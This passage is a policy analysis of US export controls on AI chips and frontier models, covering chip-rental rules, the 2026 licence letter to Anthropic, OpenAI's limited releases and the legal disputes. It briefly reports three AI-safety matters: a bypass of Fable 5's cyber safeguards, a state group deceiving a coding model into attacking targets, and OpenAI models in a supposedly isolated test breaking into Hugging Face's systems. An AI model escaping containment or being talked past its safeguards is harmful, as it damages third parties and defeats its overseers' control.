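According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit also covers computing provided to a tenant from another country if the tenant trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but a company relying on this exemption must file a report with BIS.

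Officials will review applications case by case. On paper, an application to rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese company therefore gets a more neutral review than one to sell the company those chips in China, which still faces a presumption of denial.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule appeared. The licence requirement reduces the value of such last-minute purchases, whereas Chinese chipmakers could keep the lithography machines they had bought ahead of export controls.

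### A rule about the past

BIS also claims that some of this renting was always illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence for exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says the phrase has always covered a data centre that devotes more than half of its computing to such an entity. It tells companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement.

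The phrase can have that meaning, but BIS had told the cloud industry something that suggested otherwise. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. If an operator challenges a penalty in court, the government will have to explain why BIS sought authority that it now claims it already had.

The threshold doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company that loses computing capacity in Malaysia could therefore try to rent it in Virginia. American officials can monitor a data centre in Virginia much more easily, but the rule doesn't require a licence for the rental, so they can't block it by refusing one.

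### Five countries and the Emirates

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the government considers the risk of diversion there too high. Officials will take account of how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS. If the recipient has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier can send a monthly report instead of applying for a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary can name further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

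Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The UAE had been on the 2023 list, but that list excluded countries in certain favoured groups. The UAE probably needed a separate provision because it had been admitted to the close allies' group in July 2026. Four months after that admission, the government was again asking Emirati buyers of AI chips to obtain approval.

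The rule also addresses Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and they need a licence if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer. Designers from Israel, a close American partner, can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

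The rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, licence exceptions and control on model weights. It kept the claim of worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. Without that claim, a factory in Taiwan could ignore most of the other controls.

### What reached China anyway

The January opening to China led to few legal sales. H200 exports were still minimal in July, and The Tech Portal called them limited in November. Sales could have been this low even without strict American licensing, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

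It is much harder to say how many chips have reached China illegally. Prosecutions provide the firmest evidence, but they cover only the smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

Larger estimates rest on weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so that is equivalent to more than a million H100s. Nobody outside the firm seems to have confirmed the estimate. But even a tenth of that amount would mean China had smuggled in twice the quota that the Diffusion Rule set for a middle-tier country.

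Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Singh reports criticism of the Commerce Secretary for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, according to a notice summarised in PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a page that also carries later notices.

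Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, this would not prove smuggling, because a company that rented the chips in Malaysia before November 2026 may have believed it was acting legally.

Listed companies also have an easy way around the blacklist, because they can still try to buy through subsidiaries that are not on it. BIS had planned to extend its restrictions to affiliates of companies on certain lists, but it has suspended the change again, until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's summaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that allowing H200 sales creates new enforcement problems. An inspector who finds an H200 in a Chinese data centre now has to establish whether it came with a licence.

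The November rule has had some commercial effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since it came out. Some of this business may return when BIS starts to grant licences. The figure doesn't measure how much computing Chinese developers have lost. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more of their models in China and use data centres abroad to run them.

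### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States because American companies would lose sales and rivals could spend the revenue on better chips. President Trump answered part of this complaint when he defended sales of less advanced chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Supporters of strict controls add that the best chips are scarce, so a chip refused to one buyer goes to another, but this argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

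The argument about substitution is more difficult. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the rule would slow innovation in Chinese AI firms and give Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market" (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). In the supplier game, a third seller outside the understanding makes restraint pointless. Here the third seller would be China's own chip industry, which the controls help to fund by sending Chinese buyers to it.

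Supporters can reply that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, since it's part of the current five-year plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that domestic chipmakers can't meet demand. He thinks this could start to change in 2027. If so, the controls have given the United States about five years, which may make them worthwhile if those years matter a great deal for AI. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrower restrictions with domestic investment. How long the delay lasts depends largely on China's access to chipmaking machines.

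### Aligning with a rule that keeps changing

In 2023 Rhodium Group's *All In* described the chip controls as a bet that other governments and industry would eventually stop resisting and align with American rules. A government that aligns has to pass laws, hire inspectors and turn away Chinese customers. Most of this burden comes at the start, while the benefits last only as long as Washington keeps the same policy.

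Say that alignment costs a government F at the outset and brings it b in every year that the American policy lasts. If Washington abandons the policy with probability p each year, the policy lasts 1/p years on average, and alignment is worthwhile only if

b/p > F.

The government would accept a loss equal to at most ten years' benefit if p = 0.1, but only two years' benefit if p = 0.5.

The recent record suggests a high p. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the 2023 limits. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS stopped enforcing it, and a ministry that had built its own law around the tiers would have had to start again. The January 2026 rule loosened the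 controls on chip sales to China, but the November rule then placed tighter controls on everyone who rents chips to it.

Defenders of the policy can say that some of these changes corrected mistakes. The Diffusion Rule had angered allies, and regulators need to adapt when buyers find a way around a rule. Supplier groups also revise their lists, but they do so by agreement, so members know what is coming, and they don't normally reconsider whether to restrict a buyer at all. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a correction from a concession. The November rule appeared in the week Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, with export controls expected on the agenda. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as facing a choice between deal-making with China and firm enforcement, and calls a middle path more likely than either.

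This inconsistency hurts Washington less in chip sales than it would hurt a nuclear supplier, because few other governments could sell China an equivalent. It matters much more once the chips are abroad. BIS can ask a Malaysian data centre for a list of its tenants, but it depends on the Malaysian authorities to verify it.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore was more guarded. In a joint statement carried by Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, two ministries said they were studying the details and had discussed with American officials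 how to give Singapore's companies trusted access, but they did not offer to adopt the restrictions.

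## Frontier AI models: a licence by letter and releases limited by request

Chip controls limit who can train an advanced AI model, but customers can use one without having restricted chips, because the developer runs the model in its own data centre and answers their requests over the internet. American export controls did not cover the most advanced models in any form until January 2025. In June 2026 the US government suddenly required one company to obtain licences for its two most capable models. Within two weeks, a competitor had agreed to limit the release of a comparable model at the government's request.

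### A control on weights that nobody enforced

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them and the accompanying code can run the model without the developer's help, so handing over a copy is the closest thing in AI to exporting a machine. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the American control list under a new classification, 4E091.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download, and closed models above the threshold that were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model.

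An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. To reach the threshold it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 70 million hours. A developer with 25,000 H100s could do that in just under four months. DeepSeek's V3, at 2.8 million chip-hours, used about 4 per cent as much chip time.

Training operations suit a control list because a developer can count them before anyone has tested the model, but they are a poor measure of what the model can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by November 2026 a developer could have matched a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.5 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

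The rule was fairly generous to allies. Companies based in the United States and certain partner countries could export controlled weights to any country not under an arms embargo if they stored the weights under strict security conditions. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that foreign developers produced with chips based on American technology. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS gave cloud companies a new warning sign to watch for: a customer based in certain countries asking for help to train a model covered by 4E091.

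None of this had any practical effect. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. It removed 4E091 in November 2026. Even if BIS had enforced the entry, it would have covered transfers of weights but not the use of a model through its developer's servers, which is how most foreign customers use American models.

### From 9 June to 1 July

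Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Another version, Mythos 5, was available only to a limited set of users. According to Mondaq, Anthropic explained that the two are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. In Fable 5, those safeguards were meant to limit some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had shown the government the model before releasing it.

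An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person in the world, including foreign nationals it employed in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

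Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody. Asking users for a passport would not have solved the problem. If a bank in Ohio employs an Indian engineer whose coding software sends requests to Fable 5, Anthropic sees only the bank's account, but under the letter each request could count as an export to India. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

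Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to it. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because publishing full details of the bypass would help people use it.

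On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Anthropic said it could now supply Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Officials could check a short list of American organisations, but anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

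The Commerce Department lifted both requirements on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. According to the German broadcaster DW's summary of a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

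Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The company also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship, presumably to separate users on that basis if it received another letter.

Lutnick said in a public statement, carried by CNA, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". By this account, the government had approved a product rather than a particular transfer, and the approval covered domestic customers, who were never its concern under export law. Anthropic became free to export by accepting continuing supervision. Most of that supervision now depends on the company's promises, though the government can fall back on the licence requirement.

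### Releases that developers limited

In a limited release, a developer gives a model only to selected users. Anthropic had done this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it judged too dangerous to release to the public. A few dozen organisations, including cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, could test it under a programme called Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model, working on its own, had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Early access gives the companies responsible for those products a chance to fix the vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

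HSF Kramer describes the April decision as Anthropic's own, but that doesn't make it a sacrifice. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers depend on investors' enthusiasm, and they suspect that some announcements about dangerous models are partly marketing. There is also no sign that Anthropic held back because it expected competitors to do the same, which is what Lipson would look for in cooperation between suppliers. The decision looks like one company's policy, and a rival that released a similar model to everyone the following week would not have broken any understanding.

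On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government a model before release, and officials may take up to 30 days to review its cyber capabilities and other national-security risks. The government is to develop criteria for which models count as "covered frontier models". The order expressly does not require a licence, a permit or advance clearance. When HSF Kramer wrote at the end of June, the government had not yet published the procedures or definitions.

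OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it, and officials asked the company to hold back the full public release. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had "shared with the government". It called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

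In September OpenAI began a wider release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It presented the restriction as a decision under its own safety framework. Anthropic could say the same of its restriction on Mythos Preview in April, before any developer had received a letter. By September the government had shut down a competitor's models in an afternoon, so it is harder to know how far OpenAI's decision was voluntary.

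The GPT-5.6 request came with no stated penalty. It didn't need one, because the letter to Anthropic was two weeks old and still in force for Fable 5. HSF Kramer call the review framework "not so voluntary" for this reason. A company that receives such a request has to compare the cost of a limited release, L, with the cost of a shutdown, S. If the chance of a letter is p when it refuses and q when it agrees, it should agree as long as

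L < (p − q)S.

Suppose a limited release costs 40 per cent as much as a shutdown, and a company that refuses has an even chance of getting a letter. The company should agree to limit its release only if doing so cuts that chance below 10 per cent. Anthropic's experience was discouraging, since it had given officials an early look at Fable 5 and received the letter anyway. Informal requests therefore depend on the government leaving cooperative companies alone as well as punishing the others. HSF Kramer take a more favourable view, suggesting that Anthropic may have got the controls lifted faster by negotiating instead of suing.

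### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But they call it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere. But the agency could also open one in the United States under an American name, so the argument supports better checks on all users more than it supports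 a rule about nationality.

Either ground applies only if a model is something export law can control. The act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a commodity, software or other technology, and BIS's regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A drawing of a centrifuge rotor fits this definition because a manufacturer needs it to make the rotor. A general-purpose model is less obviously necessary for any particular item, and according to Mayer Brown the letter did not identify one.

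The best candidate is probably software for breaking into computers. The Wassenaar list has covered technology for developing "intrusion software" since 2013, and the worry about Fable 5 was that it would produce working attack code. But a skilled programmer can write such code without the model, so a court might find the model useful for that purpose but not "required". The regulations mention "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown trace that word to at least 1996, when nobody had this kind of model in mind.

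The Diffusion Rule does not help the government much. It controlled model weights, but in June Anthropic was not proposing to send its weights to anyone. The rule also did not address whether a model as a whole counts as technology.

### Is access an export?

Even if a model is technology, a customer who queries it receives only the answer, and the model stays on the developer's computers. Cloud companies concluded from three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that giving a foreign customer remote access to software is not an export unless the customer also receives technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out, but the letter treated remote access to Anthropic's models as a "release", the term export law uses for showing a controlled drawing to a foreign visitor.

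The government could make a narrower argument. If a model writes controlled technology and sends it to a person in another country, that text has been exported in the ordinary sense, as an emailed drawing would be. Mayer Brown consider it possible that BIS meant to control only what the models could produce for an attacker, not access to AI models in general. This reading is easier to reconcile with the three opinions. But it would justify requiring a licence only for particular outputs, and most of what Fable 5 wrote for its customers in those three days had nothing to do with breaking into computers.

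Congress has been considering whether to give BIS the wider power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and penalise, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, announced a Senate version and said that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access.

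Opponents of the letter treat the bill as an admission that BIS lacked the authority it used in June. As with the November chip rule, BIS's own support for the bill, reported by WilmerHale, makes their case fairly strong. The case isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and "does not explicitly address" is weaker than "does not permit".

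The bill might not give BIS authority over remote access to models. Its formal purpose, printed in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is the "control of remote access of items" under the 2018 act, so it would grant that authority only if a model is an item the act covers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for rented chips, its main subject. A court could easily decide that a finished model sold as a service falls outside that definition.

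The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three other measures, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts, to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The revised AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with the bill, because it would ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips as well as their sale, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The ban as reported does not cover access to models. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the present Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

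### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, though Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion is an American company that sells legal software and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product on the model. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* quotes its complaint that "each day the directive remains in force" disrupted its operations, though the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before the shutdown.

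MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's main claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers. Legion had good reason to argue this, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review. That statute lets a court strike down an agency's action as arbitrary or poorly explained; without it, a challenger has to argue that the agency acted outside its powers. The government might also ask why a customer, and not the company that received the letter, should be able to bring the case.

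A week later the government lifted the controls. No ruling has been reported since, so the questions about technology and access remain open. American courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in force, but they make an exception when the government could issue it again. Lutnick stated explicitly in his letter of 30 June that his department could do so, which gives Legion an argument for continuing. Any future order may be just as brief, and the exporter with the clearest right to sue will also have the most to lose from annoying the government.

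### Speed and precision

Officials now have three ways to control a frontier model, and the differences between them are mostly about procedure.

| | Control list (4E091) | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the company | Four months | 90 minutes | Before release |
| Published criteria | 10²⁶ training operations | None | None |
| Users affected | Foreign recipients of the weights | In practice, everyone | Everyone outside a chosen group |
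| Treatment of allies | Exception for companies based in some of them | No exception at first | No published exception |
| Opportunity to object | Public comments on the rule | A lawsuit, with doubtful prospects | No formal one |

The letter was by far the fastest way to deal with a model already in use. A request works well only before release, because a company that has sold a product to thousands of customers can't quietly take it back from most of them. In June the government also needed the letter's legal force because the two sides disagreed about the risk. A company that believes a problem is narrow may refuse a request to withdraw its best product. A competitor with nothing yet on sale gives up only a few weeks by delaying its release.

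But the letter was a blunt measure, because it restricted access by nationality when the danger depended on what people did with the model. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian legal team could not. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations in 2025, working through ordinary accounts and telling the model that the work was defensive testing. A group like that would not have given its real nationality.

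A limited release is more precise because the developer gives access only to users it has checked. The developer can also watch a few dozen customers much more closely than several million. But everyone else has to wait, including people who would have used the model to repair their own systems, and the chosen companies get a head start over their competitors.

Neither method covers what a developer does with a model internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test it had believed was isolated, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident involved no foreign customer and no release. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how developers deploy and contain their models. An export licence is a particularly poor tool for that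 problem because it takes effect only when someone transfers something.

### Allies who lost access

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, without any remedy under their contracts. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not help, because Anthropic's service was working but the law forbade the company to provide it. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

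Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, divide the world into producer states (the United States and China) and dependent states (everyone else, to varying degrees). They cite figures showing that the two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them. If defenders need such models to keep up with attackers, a government that can withdraw them has influence over its allies' national defence. It can also restore access selectively. The partners that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American organisations, so a British or Japanese power company with the same need had to wait.

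The paper compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The paper predicts something similar with AI, and argues that assurances are even less credible here because the service belongs to private companies, which have duties to shareholders as well as to their home government.

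The comparison shows why allies will want an alternative, but it may overstate their ability to build one. A navigation system that worked well ten years ago still works, whereas a country that catches up in AI has to keep spending to stay level. The paper cites estimates that the cost of computing for a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. It accepts this difficulty and advises most governments not to try to catch up. A country could instead run existing open-weight or licensed models on computers under its own control, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper also recommends negotiating guarantees of access, pooling capability with neighbours and fixing basic security failings.

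They raise a commercial objection to their own argument. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lose a lot if foreign customers stopped trusting them, so they will lobby against another shutdown. The government overruled them in June, but gave way within three weeks. It is hard to establish how much those weeks harmed security. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software, which can be fixed without a frontier model.

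The damage to trust may matter more. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightens its terms of supply, its members have agreed to the change and buyers can read the new terms. In June the United States consulted no other government before cutting off foreign users. It has no agreement with any other supplier state about access to models, so the informal restraint in these cases was only between a government and its own companies. China also imposes controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it could withhold later generations of its companies' models, so governments that turned to Chinese models after June could lose access again.

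### "Picking the customers"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went along with the government's handling of GPT-5.6 but objected to it. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". He has a commercial interest in choosing his own customers, and export licensing has always let governments choose which foreign customers a company may supply. Under an ordinary licence, though, an official applies a published policy, a company facing refusal gets reasons and twenty days to answer, and Congress can ask for the figures. A company left off the list of GPT-5.6 partners had none of these safeguards, and the request also affected American customers, whom export law doesn't normally cover.

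It is unclear who chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI said that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it chose them and told officials, or that officials could remove names. According to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, leading developers besides Anthropic have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most powerful models. If those reports are right, licensing is mandatory in practice, despite the executive order's promise that it would not be.

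The letter at least had a signature, a date and a legal basis that lawyers could challenge. But it named only Anthropic, which was already fighting the government in court. Earlier in 2026 the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to restrict how its models could be used, including by the military. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the letter, and officials could cite a reported security flaw. A published rule covering every developer with a comparable model would have made suspicions of retaliation much easier to answer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still write such a rule by identifying the technical features that concern it and listing them in a holding category for new technologies.

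For now, the terms on which foreign customers can get the next model depend partly on the protocols that Anthropic promised to work out with the government. Those protocols are to cover future models as well as the two in the letter. An allied government deciding whether to build on such a model would want to know what the protocols contain, especially whether they entitle it to any warning.

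## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Suppliers have restricted sales of reprocessing plants for about fifty years, whereas the American licence requirement for Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. The cases also differ in who restrains whom. For nuclear goods, missiles and machine tools, governments make promises to one another and license their own exporters. For AI chips and models, the United States has acted mostly alone and relies on restraint by its own companies and the countries that host data centres.

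| Case | What is controlled | Licence element | Restraint element | How breaches come to light | Who stayed outside | What loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and fuel | Specially designed nuclear equipment and material | National licence, conditional on safeguards | No new sales without full-scope safeguards, since 1992 | Inspections, members' returns, visible construction | India, Pakistan | India's waiver, China's reading of the exception for old contracts |
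| Enrichment and reprocessing | Plants and the technology to build them | National authorisation, seldom given | "Exercise restraint" from 1978, written conditions from 2011 | Intelligence, news of contracts | Khan's network, North Korea | US-Saudi agreement of 2026 |
| Nuclear dual-use goods | Machine tools, inverters and other industrial goods | Case-by-case review, with a catch-all | Consult before approving a sale that another member refused | Denial notifications, intelligence | Pakistan, and Malaysia and the UAE as transit points | Weak enforcement, uneven adoption of list changes |
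| Missiles and drones | Rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and lesser items | Strong presumption of denial for the largest | Shared expectation of refusal, absolute for factories | Mainly American intelligence | China, North Korea | American reinterpretations for drones, 2020 and 2025 |
| CoCom and successors | Machine tools, computers, chipmaking machines | National licence, subject to allied veto until 1994 | Reports after the sale, then the unpublished deal of 2023 | Informers, intelligence, competitors | Soviet bloc, later China | End of the Cold War, Russian objections to new controls |
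| AI chips | Chips above a performance threshold, and since November 2026 large rentals abroad | American licence, policy varying by chip and buyer | No supplier group, only requests to host countries | Prosecutions, tenant records, industry estimates | Chinese chipmakers | Permission to sell H200s, January 2026 |
| Frontier AI models | Access to two models, and some weights on paper | Letter to one company | Limited releases, one at the government's request | Outside researchers, developers' monitoring | Chinese developers | Anthropic's promises of June 2026 |

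The United States did more than any other government to create these controls, and it has also done much to loosen them for reactors, enrichment, drones and AI chips.

### Precise limits and vague ones

The MTCR has kept its threshold of 500 kg over 300 km since 1987, but BIS replaced its first threshold for AI chips after a year. Much of the difference comes from how fast the technology changes. The weight of a simple nuclear warhead has not changed much since 1987, while Nvidia quickly redesigned its chips around the 2022 rule. The faster a technology changes, the more often a precise limit has to be amended. Frequent amendment is difficult for a group that needs every member's consent, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's members have found since 2022. The United States could amend its chip rules alone, but its allies then had to keep up with them.

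A precise limit also lets manufacturers know what they may sell, and Nvidia's H800 and Russia's Iskander-E both fell just inside the rules. Vague limits don't have this problem, and governments accept them more readily. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration announced a new policy on exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Stewart found that British officials took credit for persuading Washington to call for restraint instead of a moratorium. Any government could have checked whether a supplier was keeping to a moratorium, but not whether it was showing restraint.

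But a licensing officer can't apply the word "restraint" to a purchase order. The nuclear dual-use rules therefore combine an exact list with a catch-all clause, and the 2011 enrichment conditions combine specific tests with permission to consider "any relevant factors". This combination is probably the best arrangement in the seven cases, because companies get a predictable answer to routine orders and officials can still stop an unusual one. It works less well between governments, because when a supplier approves a sale after weighing factors it doesn't name, the others have to trust its judgement.

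### Records, and the price of better ones

A licence application gives officials a record of the buyer's name, a technical description and the stated use, which they can consult later. Unwritten restraint leaves very little record, as with the lapsed Dutch licence for an EUV machine and the unpublished understanding of 2023.

Licensing records depend on what exporters declare, and Toshiba Machine lied on its form. *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, compares the price of the milling machines, about $17 million, with a Pentagon estimate that the United States would have to spend $30 billion to compensate, a ratio of nearly 2,000 to one. Estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 6,000. Even the lowest estimate would have justified having an engineer inspect the machines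 before they left Japan.

Governments could learn more by inspecting more, but the inspected party would also give away more secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this trade-off and argue that two characteristics of a dual-use technology explain whether rivals manage to limit it by agreement. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and the second is how deeply it is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

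If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors need extensive access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect agreements to be hardest to reach when the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is deeply integrated. They coded both characteristics for modern armament technologies, compared them with the record of arms control, and found that the record broadly fits this expectation.

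The argument concerns arms control between rivals, but it also helps explain differences among the supplier cases. A large ballistic missile has few civilian counterparts apart from space rockets, and most companies never handle one, so governments could agree on a near-ban. An enrichment plant can serve civilian or military purposes, but there are few of them, and inspectors can monitor them without visiting the rest of the country's industry. Machine tools can also serve either purpose, but they are common. In January 1979 a British official, quoted by Stewart, said that treating every such export as suspect would penalise British companies, while accepting every reasonable explanation would risk diversion.

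The use of AI chips is at least as difficult to check. The same chip can train a translation model or a military one, and an inspector would have to examine the customer's code and data to find out which. American officials have instead based their restrictions on who the customer is. The chip rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, and the letter to Anthropic depended on users' nationality. Identity is much easier to check than use, but it is a crude substitute and leads to complaints of discrimination.

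### Discrimination and suspicion

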